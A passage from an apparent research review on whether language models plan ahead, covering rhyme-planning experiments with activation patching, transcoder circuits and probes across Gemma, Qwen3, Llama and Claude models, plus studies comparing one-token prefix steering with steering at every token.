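| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 0 |
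| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

The effect jumps abruptly between 12 and 27 billion parameters in Gemma 3. Size alone can't explain this, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't show the effect. In the smallest Qwen model, the failure at the newline means little because patching the rhyme word also failed, so this test can't locate the rhyme in that model.

Each percentage comes from 100 samples, but samples from the same pair of lines resemble one another, so the experiment effectively has only five independent cases. Ma and Rui allow for this in the layer-by-layer results by resampling whole pairs, which gives an interval of 48 to 78 per cent around the peak of 63. The rates for individual pairs at that layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Intervals built from five cases tend to be too narrow, and those for all-layer patching are narrower still because they treat the 100 samples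 as independent. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its presence in Gemma 3 27B isn't in much doubt, since the newline rates for the other models are close to zero.

The researchers repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds. They computed the vectors from 100 lines per sound and tested them on 20 held-out lines for each pair. The three largest models divided in the same way as before. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline gave the new rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines between layers 30 and 40. Patching gave it in 63 per cent, and the gap may come partly from the strength of the steering edit, which was 1.5 times the natural difference.

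Attention heads move the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the newline. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads, two in layer 28 and one in layer 30, put at least 95 per cent of their attention on the rhyme word. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, nor did replacing the top three together. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

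A stricter test isolated the route from the rhyme word through the five heads to the newline. In a first run, the researchers replaced only the rhyme word's state and recorded each head's output at the newline. In a second run, they left the prompt unchanged and inserted only those outputs. The new rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of lines, about 90 per cent of the rate achieved by replacing the newline's entire state at the best layer. Inserting outputs from random sets of heads, or from heads that attend to the comma, did not produce the new rhyme.

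The top three heads may still have some effect, even though they changed no rhymes, because a count of changed rhymes misses effects too small to change one. If the effect must reach a certain size before a rhyme changes, that would produce the jump from no changed rhymes with three heads to almost half with five.

### Small models and the last token

Éric Jacopin has run the Anthropic experiment on small open models with publicly available CLTs. In April 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first claimed to have replicated the planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but it turned out to have replicated something else.

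The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best result for the word "that" was 0.777. Like Anthropic's, the graph was flat with a single spike, but Anthropic's spike was at the newline, several tokens before the word that changed.

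The method for finding features makes a spike just before the output likely even without a plan. Jacopin scanned the CLT for features whose output vector points at a particular word in the vocabulary, which selects features that make the model write that word. At the last position, such a feature feeds almost directly into the next-token probabilities. The Anthropic team instead found its features by tracing back from a finished couplet, and its graph separates the planned "rabbit" at the newline from "say rabbit" at the end of the line.

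The revised version of July 2026 withdraws the claim about the site. According to a note at the front, the "planning site" in the first version was the final prompt token, and the newline has no causal effect in these models. The note limits the replication to the finding that a single position matters. The revision uses the name "commitment site" instead. It also withdraws an exploratory analysis of which features were active, because the code read the model's state after the MLP layer instead of before it. No causal result relied on that analysis.

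The revision weakens other claims. The first version claimed that planning is visible only through CLTs, after six other methods had failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. One of them, steering with average differences, never produced the target word in 2,520 attempts. The revision limits the claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues, whose steering vectors had worked. The results probably differ largely because the edits were made at different positions. Jacopin describes applying the methods at the planning site, meaning the last prompt token, whereas Maar and colleagues applied their vectors at the rhyme word.

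In the revision, the idea that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme also becomes only a hypothesis. It came from comparing two models that differ in many other ways, and from skipping groups of layers while Gemma wrote ten couplets. Skipping layers 22 to 25 left no rhymes, but skipping only 24 and 25 raised the number of rhymes from two to eight.

*Planning or Improvisation?*, from September 2026, tests the newline more fully. Jacopin tested seven combinations of four models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six CLTs. The only effective position was the last prompt token in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Only two combinations moved the probabilities enough to change the text. The location of the spike means little, because in Gemma all ten random features also had their largest effect on their own preferred words at the last position. The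 highest probability any of them reached was 3.6 in a million, against 0.48 for the rhyme feature. Any vector that favours a word has its largest effect at that position, and the rhyme features differ only in the size of the effect.

A sweep on prompts that end just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline and let the model write the whole last line. The edit was strong enough to change the output, since the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later didn't change. The model used the newline's state to choose the next token, and nothing in that state carried through to the end of the line.

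A search through every active CLT feature found no more features pointing to the coming rhyme at the newline than at ordinary mid-line tokens, but a plan might be stored in features the search can't recognise. Jacopin therefore tested the newline without the CLTs, replacing its entire state at every layer with the state from a nearly identical poem whose third line had a different rhyme. The other rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the edit. The experiment could have detected an effect of 1.4 per cent. If these small models store the rhyme at the newline, it has almost no influence on the last word.

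Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, meaning a limit on where the Claude finding holds, and doesn't claim to refute it. That is fair because the patching result covers small base models, which needed a couple of rhyming lines before they would rhyme.

### Which models store the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best case for a stored plan in the sense defined earlier. The newline held words that the first line suggested but didn't determine. When a word with no connection to the prompt was injected, it appeared at the end of the line, and the words before it changed to fit. The evidence comes mainly from a close study of one poem and a test on 25 others, on a model that outsiders can't examine. It also leaves open how much Claude relies on the rhyme word alongside the newline.

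Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B store the rhyme at the newline but don't depend on that position alone. The toy model shows how some seemingly contradictory results for Gemma 3 27B can be consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that later tokens give the rhyme word a weight of 0.4 and the newline a weight of 0.6. Other weights with slightly more than half on the newline would work as well.

- Swapping the newline's state gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rhyme flips by a narrow margin.
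- Steering it at 1.5 times the natural difference gives 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, a clear flip.
- Swapping the rhyme word's state after the copy gives 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the old rhyme survives.
- Blocking attention to one position leaves +0.4 or +0.6, and blocking both leaves zero.

In Gemma 3 27B, the blocking experiment alone makes the newline look dispensable, and patching alone makes it look like the only source after layer 30. Later tokens appear to read both positions, with somewhat more weight on the newline.

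The other open models keep reading the rhyme from the rhyme word itself. They include Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3 up to 70 billion and the smaller Gemma 3 models, though the smallest Qwen3 models rhyme too poorly for the test to work. The largest Qwen and Llama models resemble the toy case in which the newline holds a copy of the rhyme that later tokens don't use. Hanna and Ameisen's circuit work on Qwen3 likewise found little planning far ahead.

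One attention measurement in Gemma 2 2B points the same way. Jacopin singles out a head in layer 21 whose attention shifted most under the edit. From the last prompt token, it gives 32 per cent of its attention to position 23. The newlines in the poem about the hidden passage are at positions 9, 17 and 25, which puts position 23 at "about", the word that sets the rhyme. So just before the model writes the last word, this head appears to read the rhyme word directly, as one would expect if the model recomputes the rhyme. Attention alone doesn't establish that the output depends on that word.

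Whether "recompute" is the right word depends on what the rhyme word's state contains in the later layers. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching that position still worked in layers deep enough for the model to have added more than the word's identity. By then the state might include a candidate for the next ending, which would make it a plan stored at the rhyme word instead of the newline. A version of the "night" and "light" experiment could check this by patching the rhyme word's state, using first lines that end in the same word but lead the model to different endings. The existing results show only that these models' later words don't depend on a plan stored at the newline.

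Nobody has explained why Gemma 3 27B differs. Ma and Rui leave open whether its architecture or its training is the cause. The depth hypothesis doesn't help explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is deeper, with 80 layers to Gemma 3 27B's 62.

### Is the commitment irrevocable?

Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong. The July revision kept this claim. If it were true of rhymes, a stored plan would be hard to change once formed.

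The direct test uses one poem in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin created the commitment artificially by suppressing the "-out" features and injecting "around" at the last token from layer 22 onwards, which gave "around" a probability of 0.457. Jacopin then injected a feature for "back" at the same token, in layers 23 to 25 only, at strengths from 0 to 20, compared with 10 for the commitment. The probability of "around" rose slightly to 0.509, while that of "back" reached only 14 in a million. The attention shift in the layer 21 head stayed at 0.023 throughout, and Jacopin concludes from this that the commitment is irrevocable.

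The constant reading from the layer 21 head can't count as evidence, because the head had no way to respond to the correction. All the edits take place in one forward pass, and the correction enters at layer 23, after layer 21 has finished. For the same reason, injecting "around" at layer 22 can't have caused the original shift. Only suppressing the "-out" features, one of which starts in layer 16, could have done that.

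The probabilities of "back" also don't look like a decision that resists change.

| Strength of the correction | Probability of "back" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 15 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each five-unit increase in strength multiplied the probability of "back" by 11 or 12, with no sign of levelling off. A vector that adds a fixed amount to a word's logit for each unit of strength would produce this pattern. If the trend continued, "back" would overtake "around" at a strength a little above 40, within the range up to 100 that Jacopin tested in the September paper. The correction was also weaker because it injected "back" without suppressing "around". On a single Gemma prompt, Jacopin had found that injection combined with suppression shifted attention 13 times as much as injection alone.

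The other evidence that the decision is irrevocable comes from factual recall. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the states of the words that name a subject changed 22.5 per cent of predictions when done in the first four layers and none of 596 when done in the last four. But by the last layers, the final token's state may already contain the relevant information from those words, so changing them would have no effect, just as changing the rhyme word has little effect in Gemma 3 27B after layer 30. An edit at the final token might still reverse the decision. Jacopin acknowledges that the apparent permanence could be a general property of how transformers add up layer outputs, rather than the result of a dedicated circuit.

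The two-head experiment in Gemma 2 9B is a better test because the model committed to its original rhyme without steering. After the "brick" line, it was heading for "every trick" and had already written "And stood for years, enduring". Maar and colleagues changed the output of the two heads at that token only, and the model then favoured "sun and rain". The preference also flipped in two of the other three couplets. In the fourth, the model still favoured the original ending, but by 1.07 instead of 4.94. In the three couplets that flipped, having written half a line towards one rhyme did not stop the model from switching to another.

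## When the planned word is worked out: circuits and probes across successive tokens

An edit at the rhyme word or the newline shows which position the ending depends on, but it reveals less about when the model works out the ending. The model could work out its rhyme before the second line begins, halfway through it or one word from the end, and an edit to the rhyme word would succeed in all three cases. Researchers study the timing by tracing which internal features produced a word, or by training probes at successive tokens to find when information about a later word appears.

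### How a feature circuit works

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, a simpler relative of the cross-layer version that Anthropic used on Claude. Each transcoder imitates one MLP layer. From the vector $\mathbf{h}$ that enters the MLP, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

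The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has 163,840 entries, one for each feature, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training pulls $\hat{\mathbf{h}}'$ towards the MLP's real output and pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words its column of $W_{dec}$ makes more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen build a circuit for one prompt much as Anthropic built its graphs. They include error terms and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. This makes the remaining computation linear, so they can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the next word. The circuit is the graph of these contributions, with the small ones removed.

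With the attention weights fixed, the graph can show that a head carried a rhyme from the first line to the second, but not why the head attended to the first line at that moment. Answering a question about timing requires both, so Hanna and Ameisen had to test the reason for the attention separately.

### One word ahead

Their simplest task, the one about the accountant, has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is right 77 per cent of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and the two models in between in size got some of them.

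The features for the coming noun sometimes appeared at "is" even in models that then chose the wrong article. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the right article became less likely, but only where it was "an". In cases where a model should have chosen "an" but didn't, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did nothing. Most of the effect disappeared when they repeated the edits with all other features frozen, so the "accountant" features work mainly by activating other features that favour "an".

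When the researchers forced models to use the wrong article and then let them continue, even the best models produced the intended noun next in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases. In a second task, which gives a cleaner comparison, the model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb must agree with the number after it. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number almost every time, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models often changed the number to suit the verb, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1".

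So the small models compute the subtraction whatever the verb, and the large ones give the verb more weight than the subtraction. In the toy model from earlier, the large models have a bigger text weight $c$. If the large models encoded a number before the verb, a contradictory verb overrode it. But a forced error is an unusual input, and the model may treat it as evidence that it misread the sentence.

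The noun also controls the preceding word in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words and swapped the noun features between them. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 52 per cent in the largest.

### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

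For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each model for the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if only the vowel had to match. They then traced the circuit back from the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

The 14-billion-parameter model wrote one of these couplets, "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models produce such lines in much the same way. At the start of the second line, the model's features show little sign of an ending. About halfway through, features that usually fire two to four tokens before a line break become active. Attention heads then attend to the last word of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line of verse, and bring over features for the sound "-ayed". Those features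 stay active until the model writes "laid".

Because the circuit can't explain attention, the researchers tested the steps by editing features and heads. All of these couplets rhymed before the edits. The results are for the models with more than 0.6 billion parameters.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reverse the end-of-line features at the end of the first line (−5 times their value) | Fewer than 20 per cent of lines rhyme |
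| Reverse the near-end features throughout the second line (−5 times) | Fewer than 20 per cent of lines rhyme |
| Redirect five heads from the end of the first line to the start of the text | Rhyming is 20 to 30 points higher than in the row above, but far below 100 per cent |
| Boost the near-end features from the third token of the second line (5 times) | The rhyme arrives more than two tokens early |

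Multiplying a feature by −5 takes it well outside its normal range, and the researchers judged the lines still fluent by reading them. The last row is the most informative, because the edit only signals that the line is about to end and adds nothing about the rhyme. The models often produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray", which would be unlikely if they had picked one word in advance. They seem to have the sound available throughout the line and to use it when the near-end features become active.

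This fits the patching results for Qwen3, where swapping the state at the newline changed almost nothing and swapping the state at the rhyme word changed the rhyme. It also fits the behavior of the two heads in Gemma 2 9B that attend to the first line all the time but mostly affect the output late in the second line. By the definitions used here, fetching a sound late and then choosing a word for it counts as recomputation from the prompt.

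Steering confirms that the late retrieval step uses whatever is at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features there by −3 and added those of a different couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes. This probably understates the effect, because Qwen3 represents a rhyme's vowel and final consonant with separate features, and the researchers' rule for finding them misses some.

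### Two measures of backward planning

The steered lines also differ from the originals before the last word. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, they diverged from the original wording sooner than lines the models sampled at random. But the changed words don't necessarily lead up to the new rhyme.

To check this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered second line and the original one, then had the model fill it in with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the words it had written under steering did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

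They then turned the steering off and gave the model the steered line again. Nearly 60 per cent of the time, the model returned to the original rhyme, matching the end of the first line, even though it had written most of the steered line under the influence of another rhyme. With the original wording the figure was close to 100 per cent, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had kept only couplets that originally rhymed. The return to the original rhyme is hard to explain if the text already written carries the constraint.

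Maar and colleagues nonetheless report backward planning in all the models they tested, including several from the Qwen3 family. The two groups measure different things. Maar and colleagues hide the first line from the model in their fill-in test, so the test can detect a faint hint in the wording. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering it, so the wording matters only if it adds to the rhyme information the model can already get elsewhere.

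A line can therefore favour "-ight" enough to beat chance without affecting the result of Hanna and Ameisen's test. The 40 per cent average may also combine couplets where steering determines the rhyme with couplets where it fails completely, and a faint hint would not change the outcome in either group.

The edits also differ. Maar and colleagues' vectors may carry subject matter as well as sound, since "light", "night" and "bright" turn up in similar lines. Steering towards "-ight" could then produce a line about the sky that makes "night" a natural ending, even if the model chose none of the earlier words to reach it. That would pass the test without the first line. Hanna and Ameisen's result is better evidence on whether Qwen3 builds its lines around a rhyme, and it suggests that the model mostly doesn't.

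There are exceptions over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model activates a feature for a particular word, such as "night", just before a phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models sometimes changed their wording to fit the target word, writing "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream". But even in the largest model, only 10 per cent of continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

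### Improvised rhymes and planned code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the distinction between planning and improvising into a procedure that works on any text. They use sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions. Its output direction must rank that word among the most likely ones, and suppressing the feature at an earlier position must have three effects once the model rewrites the text from there:

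- the next token changes,
- at least one token between it and the later word changes,
- the later word disappears from the output.

A case counts as improvisation if a feature for the word matters only at the position just before the word. A case remains undecided if the word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so for each predicted token the researchers find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 active features that recovers at least 60 per cent of the original prediction on its own. They keep the features that favour a later word, suppress them in groups, and then work backwards to the earliest position where suppression still removes the word.

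Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions anywhere in the line. The features that favour "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where features for the sound combined with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab" and "must". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to write the couplet this way before they examined its internals. The result comes from one poem, and the autoencoders cover only MLP outputs, but Jacopin's whole-state patching at the newline also found almost nothing in a model of this size.

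For code, Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves. Their procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one of the 13, the model sorts a list of pairs by the second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. While the model predicts the comma after "sorted(marks", a feature three tokens back at "sorted" already promotes "1", which the model writes eight tokens after the comma. When the feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket instead and never writes "1". The feature at "sorted" thus affects both the comma and the later "1", which makes it a plausible stored plan over about a dozen tokens.

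Another of the 13 cases is less convincing. The model writes the formula for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the earliest feature for the "2" is in layer 0 at the word "find" in the prompt. The prompts open with a fixed preamble followed by "Write a function to", so "find" appears to come before the words that name the number. The state at "find" would then be the same for any task that opened this way, so it couldn't contain a plan for the factor $(n+2)$. Suppressing the feature made the model write a faulty recursive function instead, but an edit can change the output by disturbing a state that the model uses for something else. A case can therefore meet both conditions for planning even when the feature has nothing to do with the task.

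The model switched between planning and improvisation across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next within a task. The researchers found no rule that predicts which it will use.

### Reading ahead with probes

A probe can read information that later tokens don't use, as with the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3 32B. Probing successive positions therefore may not show when a model works out the word it will write.

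Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in prose. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second one that introduces a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the last prompt token predicted which of four animals the model would choose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced that token's state at every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. Later tokens could still attend to the story's first sentence. The researchers acknowledge that a plan spread over several positions could also survive this edit.

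*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids trained predictors and measures how much information early states share with later ones. The researchers trained small models of their own, the size of the smallest GPT-3. They compressed all the hidden states of a prompt, apart from those of the last layer, into a single code $Z_A$. They did the same for the final-layer state at each generated token, which determines the next word, to get $Z_B$. The mutual information between the two is

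$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other. The researchers estimate the probabilities by counting how often each pair of codes occurs together, and they divide by the largest value in each experiment.

In one task, the models learned to write strings that obey an artificial grammar. The prompt's code was most informative about the first generated token, and ten tokens later the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of that level. In another task, the prompt listed the connections of a random network, and the model had to write a path from one fixed node to another. Here the information didn't fade. For four-node paths, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

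The result for paths doesn't settle whether the model finds the whole path before writing or rereads the connections at every node. The prompt's states encode the connections, so later choices would depend on those states either way. The same problem affects the finding that the prompt's code is 7.6 times as informative about a correct path the model didn't take as about a dead end. The decline in the grammar task is more informative. Later tokens should stay dependent on the prompt if the model stored a plan or kept rereading a constraint from the prompt, but that dependence would fade if the text carried the constraint.

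Length is a property of the whole answer, so a model might naturally plan it. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a requested number of words, then looked for a representation of the length inside them. They had versions of Qwen2.5 7B answer 100 prompts that ask for 128 to 512 words, and fitted linear probes to predict the actual length of each answer. Probes on the first generated token did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly around layer 10, while probes on the last token did well from layer 2 onwards. The researchers interpreted the first result as a plan for the length and the second as a running count. At both tokens, the correlation between predicted and actual length was highest in the model trained with the paper's method.

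However, the prompt states the target length, so the probe at the first token may simply read the requested number. That number predicts the actual length well if the model follows the request closely. Training that improves obedience would therefore raise the probe's score even if the model represented nothing new at that token. A better test would hold the requested length constant and predict which answers run long. The researchers also didn't edit the hidden states, so the probes can't show whether later tokens use the length information.

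A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that representing a length and acting on it are separate skills. When they trained models only to count the words in a given text, scores for writing to length barely moved, from 46.0 to 46.8 in one 3-billion-parameter model and from 40.9 to 40.7 in another. When they combined counting with rewards for hitting the target, the scores rose to 66.4 and 69.8.

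### A limit that the model checks at every word

Researchers have traced how a language model handles one length constraint, a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the later version of a study Anthropic published in October 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of constant width. The model receives tokens, not characters, and is not told the width, so it has to infer the limit from the text.

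The model adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and each feature in a family covers one stretch of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Attention heads then twist the curve in a way that yields an estimate of the distance to the edge of the line. To decide whether to break the line, the model has to compare the space left with the length of what it would write next. The researchers found that the model represents two such quantities at right angles, so a single straight boundary separates the cases where the text fits from those where it doesn't.

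They confirmed the mechanism by intervening on it. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count. These results are stronger evidence than the length probes because they show that the output depends on the count.

Here the model can't store the answer in advance, because the space left on the line changes with every token. It can store information such as the line width and the lengths of earlier tokens, but it has to compare them again at each step. Qwen3 does something similar in couplets, where the sound at the end of the first line stays fixed, but the signal that the current line is about to end depends on how much of it the model has written. In both cases, the model stores some parts of the constraint and recomputes others.

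### What training rewards

Next-token training can teach a model to prepare information for later, because the loss at a late token depends on the earlier states that the token reads. Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$, and $L_j$ for the loss on the prediction at position $j$. The gradient that training follows is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i \le j} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

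The terms with $i < j$ train position $i$ to compute something useful at $j$. An early position can therefore learn to store a plan, but only if the plan lowers the total loss more than other uses of the same capacity would. Wu and colleagues removed the $i < j$ terms in 2024 to train the second model in their toy task.

Storing a planned rhyme may save little computation, because the word it must rhyme with stays in the context, where a few attention heads can read it when needed. Choosing the rhyme early helps only slightly, and only with the words leading up to it, since many endings suit the same beginning. Storage should help more when a result takes several steps to compute and many later tokens depend on it, as with the sums of sines in Wu and colleagues' toy task.

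Pre-training further weakens the pressure to plan. The model predicts each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Hanna and Ameisen, citing earlier work on the pitfalls of next-token prediction, point out that a model that fails to plan for "an" receives it anyway. Suppose the model gives "an" a probability of 0.2. Its loss on that token is $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.6$, but it then predicts "accountant" after the correct article, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Some pressure to plan remains, because the people who wrote the training text chose words with an ending in mind, and a model that guesses the ending will predict those words better.

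Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this protection, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure on models to plan. The available comparisons offer limited support for this. Nainani and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the 24 tasks they had classified for the instruction-tuned version, and it solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and a wrong continuation beginning with a minus sign, and suppressing the second gave the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. But they had chosen the tasks because the tuned model could solve them, and the planning tasks may be harder.

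Another option is to train a model to predict several tokens ahead at once. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, this raised accuracy on the longer path-finding task from 60 to 85 per cent and spread the prompt's information slightly more evenly along the path. It gave no clear benefit on the shorter paths, and it only slightly slowed the decline in shared information over the first ten tokens of the grammar task.

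## Steering once compared with steering at every token

Unlike a rhyme, which fixes one word at the end of a line, a refusal, a polite tone or a required answer format has to hold for a whole response that may run to hundreds of tokens. Researchers often control such properties by adding a steering vector at every generated token, but as the toy model showed, this can't distinguish storage from recomputation. Steering only once, at the end of the prompt, is more informative because the model generates every later token without further steering. If the property lasts, either the model's earlier states or its own text must account for it.

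### One token or five

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested what they call Prefix Steering, in which the edit starts at the last token of the prompt and covers only one or a few tokens. They compared it with full steering, which continues to the end of the response, on two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and two open OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion).

Three of their five tasks concern the character of a response. The model has to refuse harmful requests, respond positively to negative sentences, or respond politely to impolite ones. The other two concern the format of the final answer to a maths problem. Each steering vector, like Maar and colleagues' vectors, is an average difference between two contrasting sets of prompts. It is taken at the last prompt token. They tried four strengths, from 0.01 to 10 times the average length of a hidden state, at nine depths in the network,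 and kept the combination that gave the most control while preserving at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability. For the first three tasks, that test was MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. For the other two, it was accuracy on the maths problems. Another language model judged whether each response had the intended property.

Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it usually reduced the model's ability less. Zhu and Zhu plot the scores without listing them, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. They also varied the duration on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where longer edits added a little control but reduced ability more. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. The pattern was similar with a second method, COAST, which turns the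 hidden state towards the steering direction without changing its length.

The advantage in ability may partly reflect how they searched for a strength. Each strength they tried was ten times the one before, so the best value for full steering could easily have fallen between two of them, leaving only edits that were too weak or did unnecessary damage. This matters less for the question of plans, where the result to explain is that editing a single token had a lasting effect at all.

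Their refusal example suggests one explanation. A user asks how to adapt a published method to make a synthetic opioid. After an edit to the model's state at the last prompt token alone, the model writes "Sorry" and refuses. A response that opens with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal even without the edited state, so the edit had to change only the first word, and ordinary next-word prediction could produce the rest of the refusal.

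Steering policies that adjust their strength as the model writes give similar evidence. One of them, Dynamic Activation Composition, compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering at each step and sets the strength to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, up to a fixed cap. Zhu and Zhu note that this strength is concentrated early in the response. Later on, steering must therefore barely change the predicted words, as one would expect if the response so far already determined them. Zhu and Zhu also tested policies that weaken the edit gradually, and none of the alternatives consistently beat a short edit on both control and ability.

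### A format that appears after the reasoning

The results on the answer-format tasks are harder to explain by the opening words. Zhu and Zhu used 500 maths problems, 50 to build the vector, 50 to choose the layer and strength, and 400 for the test. To build the vector, they took the hidden state at the last prompt token when the prompt ended with a format instruction, and subtracted the state for the same problems without the instruction. One instruction asked for a last line reading "The answer is" followed by the answer in a box, drawn with a typesetting command. The other asked for the same line with the answer in plain text.

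The judge accepted a response only if it ended with the required line, so the phrase didn't count if it appeared only during the reasoning. Responses could run to 4,096 tokens. The experimenters edited one token and looked for the effect after the whole solution, and short edits still controlled the format.

A written instruction worked well for boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the instruction to box worked well because the models already tend to box mathematical answers. A boxed answer after steering is therefore weak evidence that steering has a lasting effect.

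A plain answer at the very end of the response goes against that habit. The steered prompt contains the problem but no format instruction, so the model can't get the format from the prompt when it writes the last line. The format must come from the edited state or from something in the reasoning.

The reasoning could affect the format of the last line in several ways. The vector comes from prompts that ask for a particular ending, so a steered model might mention the format when it starts its solution. It might also write all its working in plain text, making a plain last line more likely. The judge looked only at the ending, so the scores can't show whether either happened. A direct check would keep the steered reasoning, remove the edit and let the model write the last line again, which is one of the tests that hold the text fixed.

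### How an edited token acts like an extra word

Attention at every later token can use the edited key and value at the last prompt token. Zhu and Zhu's proof that one edited token can stand in for an added prompt token shows how this could sustain a property, at least within one attention head. The vector makes the edited token's value the weighted average of its original value and the added token's. It also changes the key so that the edited token receives as much attention as the two tokens would have received together.

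The vector is built for one reading token, but it also matches at a later token if the difference between the two tokens' queries is orthogonal to two particular directions in key space. With $d_k$-dimensional keys, the query can therefore change along at least $d_k - 2$ dimensions without breaking the match. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of queries that match exactly. Steering more tokens, or replacing a longer prompt, generally adds more such directions and makes the match harder to keep. Measurements in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model followed this pattern, although its attention includes normalisation and position encoding, which the proof leaves out.

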